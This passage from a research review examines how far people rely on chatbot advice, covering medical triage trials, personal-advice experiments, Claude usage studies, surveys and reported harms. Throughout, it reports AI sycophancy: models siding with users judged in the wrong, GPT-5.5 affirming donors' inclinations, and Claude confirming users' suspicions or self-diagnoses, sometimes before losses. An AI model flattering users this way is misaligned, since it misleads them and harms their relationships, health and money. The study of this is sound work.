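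Studies of newer models without real users give mixed results. In early 2026, Ramaswamy and colleagues reported that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 and traced such failures partly to the exam format, in which a model must pick one of four lettered options. Accuracy rose by 6.4 points when the researchers wrote the cases as a patient might and let the models answer freely. An exam can therefore underestimate as well as overestimate how a model performs in conversation. But because the researchers wrote the messages, the models did not have to cope with what a real patient would forget to mention.

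Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* describes a trial in which 98 patients at a Boston clinic talked to a chatbot up to five days before an appointment, while doctors watched. The chatbot's suggestions matched the confirmed diagnosis in more than half of cases. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), the doctors never had to stop a conversation on the safety grounds they had set in advance, though they corrected or added to as many as six conversations.

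This result is encouraging about the first loss, since the chatbot evidently got useful information from many real patients. It is weaker evidence about the second loss, because the patients already had an appointment and did not have to decide alone whether to seek care. The study also had no comparison group, took place at a single hospital and was funded by Google's parent company.

The closest thing to a repeat of the British trial ran at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in China from April to July 2025. Its registry entry, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, lists 6,360 adults and 48 short medical scenarios. Participants guessed the cause and chose a level of care, then used either a DeepSeek model (v3 or r1) or a search engine and answered again. The entry lists the trial as complete but gives no results.

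Its two-stage design should show how often people abandon a right first guess and how often a chatbot corrects a wrong one, neither of which the British trial could show. One exclusion rule may make the chatbot look more helpful than it is. The researchers excluded chatbot users who finished in under six minutes, but search users only if they finished in under three, so the people most likely to send one vague message and accept the reply may be missing from the results.

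Other researchers are trying to reduce the first loss by having the chatbot ask questions. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports that users valued such questions even when they delayed the answer. *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public*, from Lahore University of Management Sciences, describes a trial in Pakistan that began recruiting 220 people in July 2026. The trial compares an ordinary chatbot with one that must ask about the patient's history first and then list possible conditions, how likely each is and what to do. That design addresses both losses, but both chatbots run on GPT-4o, so the results will be more informative about the value of good questions than about the newest models.

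## Trials of personal advice: do people act on it, and does it help?

Researchers can't count errors in personal advice as they can in advice about gallstones, where doctors can agree on what the patient should do. No panel can say whether a particular person should change careers or forgive a friend, so researchers mostly look at what happens afterwards. They ask people whether they acted on the advice, measure their well-being some weeks later, or give them a decision that involves real money. They can also have professionals review the advice itself.

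All of these methods have weaknesses. People may misremember or exaggerate what they did, and their well-being depends on far more than one conversation. A donation is real behaviour, but there is no correct amount to give. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), clinicians, careers coaches and relationship counsellors rated AI-written advice for harm on a scale from 0 to 4, but their agreement was only slight to fair. Readers' preferences are even weaker evidence, because people can like advice that doesn't help them. Knowledge at Wharton reports that people preferred ChatGPT's ethical advice to a New York Times columnist's 59.6% of the time.

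### What people did after a 20-minute conversation

Luettgau and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, collected those ratings in a trial with 2,302 British adults. In July 2025 each participant had a 20-minute text conversation with GPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned participants to nine groups, eight of which discussed a personal problem with health, work or relationships. Across these eight, the researchers varied whether they told the model to emphasise safety, told it to suggest concrete steps, and gave it the person's background and answers to a questionnaire about the problem. The ninth, a control group, talked about a hobby or interest.

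About 95% of participants returned for a second session two to three weeks later. Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice. The chatbot had also made suggestions to the people who talked about hobbies, and 59.5% of them said they had followed those. Much of the 75.6% may therefore reflect how easy the suggestions were to follow, or how readily people say yes to the question.

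Nobody checked these reports. Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have misremembered or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. The figure also includes people who would have done the same anyway. For example, someone who had already decided to ask for a pay rise could truthfully say they had followed the chatbot's advice if it encouraged them to ask.

Of the three variations, only personalisation reliably changed how many people followed the advice. When the model had the person's details, 77.7% followed it, compared with 73.6% when it did not. The difference is small, but commercial chatbots that remember months of conversations have much more information about a user than one questionnaire provides.

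People followed advice about health most often (73.0%), then relationships (70.5%) and careers (64.8%). All three rates are below the overall rate of 75.6%, probably because the two calculations left out different people. Participants followed advice most often for problems of medium severity. Even among those who rated their problem as very severe, 62% said they had followed the advice.

Luettgau and colleagues also had a language model grade the stakes of the main advice in each conversation, based on how consequential it was, how hard it would be to reverse and how much time it would take. People followed high-stakes advice more than 60% of the time, and the rate did not clearly decline as the stakes rose, which the researchers call a potential miscalibration. But they did not assign people to more or less serious problems, so the comparison is between different people with different problems.

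The advice brought no lasting gain in well-being compared with talking about hobbies. Luettgau and colleagues combined questionnaires on mood, sleep, anxiety, work and social life into a single well-being score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than the hobby group. By the second session the difference had disappeared. People who said they had followed the advice had improved more than those who had not, but this was just as true of the hobby group. Motivated people may be more likely both to act on suggestions and to feel better.

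Every participant talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether either conversation was better than none. A broad well-being score could also miss a benefit. If someone learned how to raise a problem with their manager and did so successfully, their sleep and general mood might hardly change.

There was little sign of harm. A second model screened every reply, and a later review found potentially harmful advice in 0.09% of them. Without the screening, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one such reply. The screening model was trained on the professionals' ratings, after the researchers removed the examples on which raters disagreed most. The low rate is therefore better evidence about plainly dangerous advice than about debatable advice, such as a suggestion to cut off a relative.

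### When the decision costs money

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) observed a decision instead of asking about it later. Participants were entered in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would donate to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some discussed the choice with GPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some not at all. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisers.

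Participants rated the AI well above the human advisers for rationality, trustworthiness and the quality of its advice. The AI also wrote far more, an average of 525 words per conversation compared with 64.5. Yet the average donations did not differ significantly:

| Adviser | Average donation |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | £25.80 |
| Another participant | £28.30 |
| None | £30.40 |

The evidence is too weak to conclude that the AI had no effect. Donations were £4.60 lower with the AI than with no adviser, with a margin of error from about £10 lower to £1 higher. The researchers calculated that the data were only about 2.4 times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one. The evidence that AI and human advisers had the same effect is somewhat stronger.

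The conversations may explain why the donations changed so little. GPT-5.5 affirmed what the person was inclined to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, and it never openly challenged anyone. When Maier and colleagues put the donation question to the model directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In the conversations where it suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. Maier and colleagues conclude that the model had adapted to the user's point of view.

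### Can both results be right?

The two trials measured different things, which alone could explain much of their apparent conflict. Suppose someone plans to give £30, hears from the chatbot that £30 is a thoughtful compromise, and gives £30. Luettgau and colleagues would count this person as having followed the advice, while Maier and colleagues' comparison would show no effect. If chatbots mostly endorse what people already intend, we would expect a high rate of following advice and a negligible change in behaviour.

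Participants' first preferences strongly predicted their final donations. In a dissertation at the University of Regensburg, Wolff found that people revised moral and everyday decisions mainly when advice opposed their first choice, whether it came from an AI or a person. GPT-5.5's advice rarely opposed donors' first preferences.

Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. A suggestion of about £37 might raise the donation of someone who planned to give nothing and lower that of someone who planned to give everything. A few participants changed their donation by more than £50 after talking to an adviser.

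Whether people follow advice may also depend on what it encourages them to do. *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2023) reports an experiment in which people followed advice that encouraged dishonesty but not advice that encouraged honesty, whether an AI or a human wrote it. People may be more willing to follow advice that lets them do what benefits them. GPT-5.5's average suggestion was about £11 more than its users eventually gave, so following it would have cost many of them money.

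Endorsement can't explain everything, however. Luettgau and colleagues found that people were more likely to follow advice that surprised them, which suggests that the chatbot gave some of them new ideas. A chatbot has more room to do this in a conversation about a career, where it can suggest a course or a way to approach an employer, than when someone is choosing a number between 0 and 97. So chatbots may influence how people pursue a goal more than what they want, though neither trial tested this directly.

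### Do the reasons matter?

People can seldom judge the quality of moral advice directly. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) notes that they therefore tend to infer it from the quality of the adviser. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) found something different in three experiments on everyday dilemmas, reported in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*.

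In one dilemma, a person has promised to sell a laptop to their uncle for $200, then finds it would sell for $300 online. Participants marked what the person should do on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the generous one. GPT-4o's advice moved their answers in the direction it recommended. The effect was about the same whether the researchers said the advice came from ChatGPT or from a philosopher, although participants rated the philosopher as more reliable.

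In the second experiment, 490 participants first asked an AI adviser about other problems. For half of them, the researchers had told the model to give useless advice. It told one person with lazy teammates to hold "daily interpretive dance sessions". These participants rated the adviser much lower, but its later advice on the dilemma changed their answers as much as it changed the answers of those who had received sensible replies.

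Bad reasons did matter when they came with the recommendation. In the third experiment, 663 people read advice to take the selfish option. One version gave plausible reasons, a second only restated the dilemma, and a third gave absurd reasons, such as that a laptop might become sentient and feel underappreciated. The absurd reasons moved answers about seven points away from the selfish option. The restatement moved them about seven points towards it, and plausible reasons were no more persuasive than the restatement. *Justification optional*, an experiment with 1,269 people, likewise found that people accepted moral advice no more readily when it came with reasons.

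Landes and colleagues conclude that people check only whether advice "seems good enough" and then defer to it. But someone told to take the higher price can see the reason without an explanation, since $300 is more than $200. The recommendation may also have prompted some participants to think of their own reasons. And the reasons that were meant to be good were rather weak. One was that the uncle would probably understand.

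People can evidently reject nonsense, but this gives them little protection in practice, because a modern chatbot's bad advice is rarely nonsense. It is more likely to be a fluent argument that leaves out the other person's side. The experiments also recorded opinions about imaginary people, and participants had nothing to lose by agreeing.

### Advice from a chatbot that knows the user

A single conversation may be a poor guide to what happens when people return to the same adviser every day. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) studied 992 people who discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes on each of five days. One group's chatbot received summaries of their earlier conversations, another's received a profile based on a long questionnaire, and the third's had no personal information.

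After the first day, both personalised groups were less willing than the third group to accept and act on the chatbot's suggestions. Willingness then rose in all groups, and fastest among people whose chatbot had their profile. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that advice from a chatbot that seems to know too much may feel intrusive at first. That can't fully explain the result, because the chatbot with summaries had no earlier conversations to draw on during the first session. The researchers also note that the instructions for personalising its replies may have made the difference.

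The studies measured different things, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the British trial, where personalisation slightly increased the share of people who followed advice. Akbulut and colleagues measured how willing people said they were to follow advice, while Luettgau and colleagues asked weeks later what people had done. Both found small or short-lived effects, so personalisation probably matters less than its promoters or critics assume. Neither study tested a chatbot with access to someone's email or years of conversations.

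Akbulut and colleagues also tested overreliance directly. At the end of the study, participants judged an AI's suggestions for unusual uses of a household object. Some suggestions were impossible, and participants believed that part of their bonus depended on giving plausible answers. People in the personalised groups accepted no more impossible suggestions than other participants did. This result is reassuring about obvious errors, but the task is a weak test of whether someone would accept poor advice about their marriage.

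### Advice that takes the user's side

Sycophancy is especially hard to detect in personal advice, because there is usually no fact to expose it. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average.

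The researchers then ran three experiments on how such replies affect people. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four conflicts and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. The researchers also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and whether they attributed it to a person or an AI. In the third, participants described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight turns with a model set up to approve or disapprove. Afterwards, they rated how strongly they felt they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

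| Experiment | Participants | Effect of approval on feeling in the right | Effect on willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, tone varied | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, stated source varied | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Both scales ran from 1 to 7, and the figures are differences from the groups that received disapproving replies. Neither the stated source nor the tone significantly affected either judgement. Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received disapproving replies, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approving ones. Even so, people rated the approving replies as better and were more willing to reuse the AI that gave them.

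The experiments had no neutral group because, Cheng and colleagues explain, participants often took "neutral" replies as approval. The differences could therefore come from approval making people more stubborn, disapproval making them more contrite, or both. The third experiment also doesn't show whether approval made people's judgement worse. In the preprint of the study, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) say they deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts, so some participants may have been in the right, and feeling less need to apologise would not be a mistake for them.

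A later study, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), did include a neutral AI, which offered several perspectives without taking a side. In an experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic AI did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Someone can feel more justified without blaming the other person more, so this doesn't contradict Cheng and colleagues, but it suggests that disapproval produced part of the difference they found.

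The same researchers followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Those with an AI talked to it every other day about matters such as relationships, careers and habits. People with the sycophantic version felt better after the conversations and intended more strongly to act on its advice than people with the neutral one. They did not become more intellectually humble or feel better understood by other people. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), though they spent no less time with others. As in the British trial, the results suggest that people can value advice and intend to act on it without their lives clearly improving.

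### Is it overreliance if the advice does no measurable good?

Following advice that brings no measurable benefit isn't necessarily overreliance, even by the test Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues proposed, which is whether people get what they wanted. Luettgau and colleagues measured well-being, not whether participants got the pay rise or reconciliation they hoped for, so we can't tell how many of the 75.6% who followed the advice relied on it too much.

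By the strategy standard, many of the people who followed the advice probably acted sensibly. Going for a walk before work or writing down what to say to a sister takes little effort, so trying it is reasonable if it has a fair chance of helping. The benefit could be worthwhile but too small to affect a general well-being score.

The strategy standard is harder to meet when the stakes are high. Luettgau and colleagues worry that people followed high-stakes advice about as often as other advice. But higher stakes are a reason to check advice more carefully, not necessarily to reject it. Someone who resigns as a chatbot suggested, after discussing the decision with their partner and a former colleague, has not relied on the chatbot too much. The trial did not record whether participants had consulted anyone else.

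Harmless advice can still leave people worse off if it replaces a better conversation. In another experiment by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, with 592 participants, those who had discussed a problem with a sycophantic AI were more likely than users of a neutral one to feel that they had already talked about it enough. If they then didn't call a friend who would have disagreed with them, a survey about the chatbot's advice would not detect that loss.

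Landes and colleagues raise a different objection, which applies even to good advice. Drawing on moral philosophy, they argue that people who defer on moral questions fail to develop their own understanding. Other philosophers care more about whether people act well, and would accept deference to a reliable adviser. The objection is stronger for someone deciding whether to care for an ageing parent than for someone selling a laptop. Measures of well-being can't settle the objection, because it concerns how people reach a decision.

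People who mistake an AI's agreement for an independent opinion are the clearest candidates for overreliance. Cheng and colleagues' participants often described the sycophantic AI as "objective", "fair" or "honest" when it had only repeated their own view. Someone who refuses to apologise because a seemingly impartial AI took their side has no better reason to refuse than they had before asking, even if they were right.

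## Evidence from ordinary use: chat records, surveys and reported harm

In experiments, people often follow wrong answers and leave out facts that a chatbot needs. Researchers have looked for the same behaviour in ordinary life by analysing chat records, surveying users and tracking browsing. The chat records confirm that people often leave out needed facts, and the browsing data suggest that they rarely open the sources behind an AI's answer. None of this evidence shows how often people act on wrong advice, because no dataset records the question, the answer, any check the user made and the result for the same people.

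### How much chatbot use is advice

Chatterji and colleagues (2025) analyzed more than 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in OpenAI's main study of how people use the product (cited in Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*). Practical guidance made up 28.8% of use and seeking information 24.4%. Only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection.

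*How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, used a narrower definition: conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. About 6% of some 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026, each from a different user, fit this definition. Of these, 27% were about health and wellness, 26% about careers, 12% about relationships and 11% about personal finance.

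The 6% excludes requests for general information, such as the symptoms of gallstones, even though someone may use the answer to decide whether to see a doctor. Advice that people could rely on too much is therefore more common than 6%, but neither company's categories show how much more.

### Who leads the conversation

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the largest independent study of how people work with a chatbot. It covers 249,834 Claude conversations from 25 April to 9 May 2026. The Stanford researchers wrote the questions, and Anthropic applied them to the conversations using Clio, a tool in which a language model labels each conversation and researchers see only totals for groups of conversations.

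One label placed each conversation on a five-level scale of human agency, from the AI acting alone at the lowest level to the person being in complete control at the highest. In 72% of conversations, the person led and the AI assisted, which is the fourth level. Another 18.2% were at the two lowest levels. People gave the AI the most control when they wanted a slide presentation, where 58.7% of conversations were at those two levels, and very little when they wanted personal medical guidance (4.9%).

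Shao and colleagues conclude that users mostly engage with AI actively rather than passively deferring to it. But the scale measures who directs the work, and overreliance depends on whether the person had good reason to believe the result. Someone can lead a conversation and still accept a bad answer. For example, a person who asks whether a stiff neck is serious, reads that it isn't and goes to bed has led the whole conversation. Medical conversations will nearly always look human-led, because a chatbot can't see a doctor on anyone's behalf.

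The researchers graded each task's stakes by whether it could be undone, whether it affected other people and how much damage a mistake could do. From the lowest stakes to the highest, the share of conversations in which users took the output unchanged fell from 21% to 13%, and the average length rose from 6.5 turns to 12.4. This fits the experiments in which people took more care when money was at stake.

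However, users can change an answer without checking it. Someone can rewrite every sentence of a letter to a landlord and keep the wrong legal deadline. In the highest-stakes conversations, 21% of users mainly asked for explanations or more detail, compared with 11% one level below. Those answers may help users understand the advice, but they come from the same chatbot. Shao and colleagues are concerned that users reworked and criticised answers less at the highest level than at the one below.

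The labels are also less certain than a sample of 250,000 suggests, so the 72% figure is best read as "most". For each label, the researchers compared the model's judgement with their own on ten conversations from a public collection. The judgements matched 56% of the time at first, and the researchers rewrote the model's instructions until all ten matched. A later trial on 10,000 conversations tested whether the labels varied enough to be useful, not whether they were right.

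### Friction, and the errors that cause none

Shao and colleagues found friction, meaning anything that slowed the user's progress, in 49.7% of conversations. In 18.8% of those cases, the cause was that the user gave too little information, and in another 42.0% the model misinterpreted a request because it was incomplete. Incomplete requests therefore played a part in roughly 30% of all conversations. In the laboratory, about half of the users whose conversations Bean and colleagues read closely also began with incomplete descriptions. Shao and colleagues' findings are the clearest sign that this pattern also appears in ordinary use.

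False statements by the model caused 8.3% of the friction, and this friction occurred in about 4% of all conversations. Neither figure is Claude's error rate, because the measure leaves out errors that users accepted without noticing, which matter most for overreliance. If a user believes a false statement and leaves satisfied, the conversation contains no friction.

When friction arose, users tried to fix it 78.7% of the time. Challenging the model's reasoning led to what the researchers call a productive outcome, such as clarification or learning, in 81.5% of the conversations where users tried it. Rewording the request worked less well.

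Anthropic's study of personal guidance is a reason to be cautious about that 81.5%. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations in which the user pushed back and 9% of those in which they didn't. It was sycophantic in 25% of conversations about relationships, the topic on which users pushed back most. A user who objects that their partner really is to blame, and gets Claude to agree, may seem to have cleared up a misunderstanding. But a challenge is probably more likely to improve an answer when a fact, such as a date, could settle the question, and in a quarrel Claude has heard only one side. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in a test using difficult relationship conversations, so these rates may already be out of date.

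The findings on learning have a similar limit. Claude taught the user something in 67% of the conversations that Shao and colleagues could assess. Only 15% of this teaching concerned academic work, while 18% concerned health and lifestyle. But nobody tested what the users had learned. A clear explanation of how a pension works could help someone spot bad advice later, or it could just make the current advice more convincing.

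Across 19 countries, Claude taught users about equally often regardless of how well prepared for AI a published index rated their government. In countries with higher ratings, users more often asked for explanations and less often used the output directly. Because the index rates governments rather than users, this difference may reflect who uses Claude in each country or what work they do there.

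### Students with a quiz to finish

Zheng and colleagues' field study has something that the Claude records lack, which is a correct answer to each question. In autumn 2023, ChatGPT-4 replaced students' usual study partners for 30 minutes in real university sessions, and teaching assistants marked the answers. ChatGPT was wrong in 17.8% of the 315 conversations. The researchers' counts can be regrouped to show what students did in each case:

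| ChatGPT's reply | Conversations | Student followed it | Right answer after following | Right answer after not following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and relevant | 212 | 131 (62%) | 65 of 131 | 35 of 81 |
| Correct but not relevant | 47 | 2 (4%) | 1 of 2 | 6 of 45 |
| Wrong | 56 | 30 (54%) | 17 of 30 | 9 of 26 |

In Zheng and colleagues' table, students followed ChatGPT's wrong replies in 54% of cases, not much less than the 62% for correct and relevant ones. This suggests overreliance by the definition most experimenters use. Zheng and colleagues instead conclude that students relied little on ChatGPT and did not overrely on it. They reached this conclusion by counting a followed wrong reply as inappropriate reliance only if the student's final answer was also wrong, which leaves 13 cases.

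Oddly, the table shows that students who followed a wrong reply ended up right 57% of the time, more often than those who followed a correct and relevant one (50%). Some of the errors may have been in steps that didn't affect the answer. The labels may also be unreliable, since GPT-4o assigned them and agreed with human experts in just over 85% of the cases the researchers checked. With only 56 wrong replies, a few mistaken labels could change this result. The 54% is roughly what one would expect from the laboratory findings, but it only weakly confirms them.

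The study is more convincing about what users contribute. Some students asked whether "this" could be solved by a certain method without saying what "this" was, so ChatGPT couldn't help. Others got a correct formula and misapplied it. One student learned that a change in entropy is heat divided by temperature, then divided by 20 instead of 293, presumably because they used degrees Celsius rather than kelvins. The student had asked ChatGPT only for the formula, so it couldn't catch the mistake. A borrower could make a similar mistake by entering a yearly interest rate into a correct loan repayment formula that needs a monthly one.

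### Conversations that weaken the user's own judgement

Anthropic also looked for conversations that could leave people worse at judging their own situation. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Clio to examine 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for the risk that a user would come to believe something false, adopt value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their own values. They rated the risk of false belief as severe if, for example, Claude confirmed a user's self-diagnosis without any caveat.

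Severe risks were rare. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns*, a summary of the study, reports that about one conversation in 1,300 carried a severe risk of false belief, one in 2,100 a severe risk of borrowed value judgements, and one in 6,000 a severe risk of actions against the user's values. Mild risks were much more common, occurring in between one in 70 and one in 50 conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind.

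The chatbot most commonly contributed to false beliefs by agreeing with what the user already thought, often about what someone else was thinking or feeling. Users typically asked for this agreement and built on the replies. Many of the wrong ideas therefore came from the users themselves, unlike the errors that researchers plant in experiments. Severe risks seldom depended on the chatbot inventing anything.

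Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that people had gone on to adopt a false belief or act in a way they regretted. They found signs of false belief in about 720 of the 1.5 million conversations (0.048%) and signs of regretted action in about 270 (0.018%). They consider these figures lower bounds, because someone who follows bad advice may never return to the chat to say so. Among conversations with at least a moderate risk, such signs were more common when the user treated Claude as an authority. Similarly, in the experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers.

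Users' ratings wouldn't have revealed the problem. People gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe risk. They did so less often than usual when there were signs that they had acted on Claude's words or accepted its value judgements and regretted it, but not when they had adopted a false belief. That makes sense, since someone who still believes a false answer has no reason to rate it poorly.

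These labels also need some allowance for error. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels, and a model rating of "moderate" counted as agreeing with a human rating of "mild". The same researchers found that, among conversations that users rated, risky ones became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. They couldn't tell whether this was because of a change in Claude, in its users or in the kinds of conversation that people chose to rate.

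### What happens outside the chat

Chat records end when the user stops typing, so they don't show whether the user then called a doctor, checked the tax office's website or did as the chatbot suggested. In Anthropic's study of personal guidance, 22% of people mentioned having sought help elsewhere, from family, friends, professionals or digital sources. The others may have done so without mentioning it. Some users told Claude they were asking an AI because they couldn't get or afford a professional, so the chatbot may have been their only adviser.

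Transcripts also can't show whom people would have asked instead. Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. During the longer break, people reported asking others for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to AI. They also met more people in person and became slightly less lonely. Most participants used AI mainly for productivity, so the result may not apply to advice about a marriage or an illness. But it suggests that a chatbot sometimes replaces a person who could have asked a question or disagreed.

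### What people say they ask and do

Surveys can cover what happened after the chat, but they depend on respondents' memory and honesty. In the broadest recent one, the polling company Gallup questioned more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 68% had asked AI for advice and 82% had used it to look up information. These figures don't show what the advice was about, so a question about which trainers to buy counts the same as one about leaving home. They also don't show whether anyone took the advice.

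Fewer people use chatbots for personal troubles, but many still do. A May 2026 survey for the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) found that 27% of American adults used AI for social, emotional or personal purposes. About 14% of all adults, or 53% of those users, said they turned to it for advice on difficult situations with other people. AFP's *English youngsters turn to AI for advice* (2025) reports a YouGov poll, commissioned by a youth charity, which found that around 40% of young people in England went to AI for advice, support or company. Only 6% of those who talked to chatbots trusted them more than a real person.

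Health surveys give the most detail about what people did after consulting AI. KFF (2026), a health research organisation, polled 1,343 American adults in February and March 2026 and found that 32% had asked AI about their physical or mental health in the past year. About 16% of all adults had used it to help decide whether to seek medical care. Participants in the British medical trial made this decision no better with a chatbot than without one.

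Of those who had asked AI about their physical health, 58% said they later followed up with a doctor or other provider, compared with 42% of those who had asked about their mental health. Young adults were less likely to follow up. Among all people aged 18 to 29, 36% had asked AI about their physical health, and 21% had asked and then not seen a doctor, which is more than half of those who asked.

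Some of the 58% may have already had an appointment and never mentioned the chatbot's advice, in which case the visit wasn't a check on it. Many of the others may have had a minor illness, such as a cold, that didn't need a doctor. Among AI health users, 19% said that being unable to afford a provider was a major reason for asking AI, as did 29% of those under 30. Someone who can't pay for a doctor may follow a chatbot because the alternative is no advice, and doing so can be sensible by the strategy standard even if the advice turns out to be wrong.

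Some people skip care because of what an AI told them. HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026) describes a survey of more than 5,500 American adults that Gallup ran with West Health in late 2025. Fox 5 NY's *AI shaping our health care decisions* reports that 14% said they had skipped a doctor's visit because of information from AI, and 19% felt able to skip a medical test. These are most likely shares of the people who had recently used AI for health, since only they could have given those answers. However, 22% thought AI had helped them identify a problem sooner.

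The survey doesn't show whether the 14% were right to skip a medical visit. If a chatbot correctly tells someone that a mild sprain will heal, skipping the visit saves money and leaves an appointment for another patient. PBS describes an assistant principal who sometimes works 70 hours a week and doesn't have time to see a doctor about problems she considers minor. Her decision will usually be a good one, but a symptom that seems minor could be serious, and she might not find that out before answering a survey.

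Users' satisfaction doesn't show how good the answers are either, because most people can't judge medical advice. In KFF's poll, 92% of those who had asked about physical health were at least somewhat satisfied with the answers, although only 19% were very satisfied. People may also overrate their ability to spot errors. In a second poll in May 2026, 69% of those who used AI for health at least monthly were confident they could tell true information from false, compared with 51% of those who used it less or never (KFF, 2026). Frequent users may have learned what to look for, or people who were already confident may use AI more often.

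### Checks that people report and checks that researchers observe

People report much more checking than researchers see them do. In the survey on hallucinations described earlier, 38% said they always verified a chatbot's answers and 51% said they did so selectively. The Pew Research Center instead recorded the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025, covering nearly 69,000 Google searches. The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link* gives the main results:

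| | AI summary shown | No AI summary |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked a source inside the summary | 1% | n/a |
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

The 38% and 1% figures count different things, so the gap between them doesn't prove that people exaggerate. The survey figure is a share of people, and Pew's is a share of searches. Someone who opens a source once in 100 searches, when a medicine is involved, could truthfully claim to check selectively, but not always. The survey was also about chatbots, which people choose to consult, while Google adds its summaries to searches automatically.

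Many searches, such as one for a film's release date, don't need checking. Pew's figures don't separate these from searches about drug doses or pension rules, so they can't show whether people check the answers that matter. Google also doesn't choose at random which searches get a summary. If it favours simple questions, some people who saw a summary would have stopped early without one.

Even with these allowances, 1% is very low. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, about four in ten people looked at an outside website for every question, but they knew that researchers were recording their browsing and had been given a task to get right. People at home have neither reason to check, so experiments may overstate how often users look beyond the answer.

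### Reported harm

Unlike most chat records and surveys, accounts of harm describe a bad result that someone connects to a chatbot. The fullest descriptions in Anthropic's research are summaries of about 50 conversations of each kind, written so that no individual can be identified.

In one group, people asked Claude what to say to a partner, a former partner or a relative, then sent a message that Claude had drafted or coached them to write. Many regretted it at once and said that the message hadn't sounded like them. Some reported that the other person had blocked or rejected them, or that the argument had got worse. Angry people can also do harm with messages they write themselves, so it is unknown whether Claude's help made the outcomes worse. The records also contain nothing from the recipients.

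In the other group, people brought suspicions or elaborate theories, and Claude confirmed them. They appeared to act on these beliefs by cancelling subscriptions, confronting people or ending relationships. The summaries include reports of lost money, legal trouble and effects on health. Most of these people kept their beliefs and expressed no regret. It is unclear how firmly they held the beliefs before the conversation, or whether they would have acted on them anyway. It is also hard to know how much of the reported damage happened, because the only account comes from someone whose view of events may already be distorted.

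*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a case about an airline's misleading chatbot, is better documented because a tribunal examined it and the loss was financial, which is easier to establish than what someone might otherwise have felt or done. Few people take a dispute over a chatbot's answer to a tribunal.

Cases like these prove that a chatbot's advice can contribute to harm, but not how often it does. Estimating that requires knowing how many people received similar advice and what happened to them. If a chatbot's advice harmed 100 people, the case reports would look the same whether 10,000 people had asked similar questions, a risk of one in 100, or ten million had, a risk of one in 100,000.

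Selection can bias counts of reported harm in both directions. Dramatic cases attract attention, while someone who pays too much tax for years may never learn that the chatbot was wrong. Nobody reports the cases in which a chatbot correctly sent someone to hospital. Anthropic's figures come from a known total number of conversations, so they can be used to calculate a rate. Signs of regretted action appeared in about one conversation in 5,600. At 100 million conversations a day, the volume that Sharma and colleagues use for illustration, that would be about 18,000 conversations. But this estimate assumes that other chatbots and their users resemble Claude and its users in one week of December 2025, and it counts only people who came back to say what had happened.

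## Studies of the working process: what separates good collaboration from poor

Chat records seldom show whether the user made a good decision. In a smaller group of studies, researchers record how people work with an AI and also grade the result, so they can see which habits go with good results. Most of these studies can't show that the habits cause the results, because someone who reads the instructions first, for example, may also be the kind of person who spots errors.

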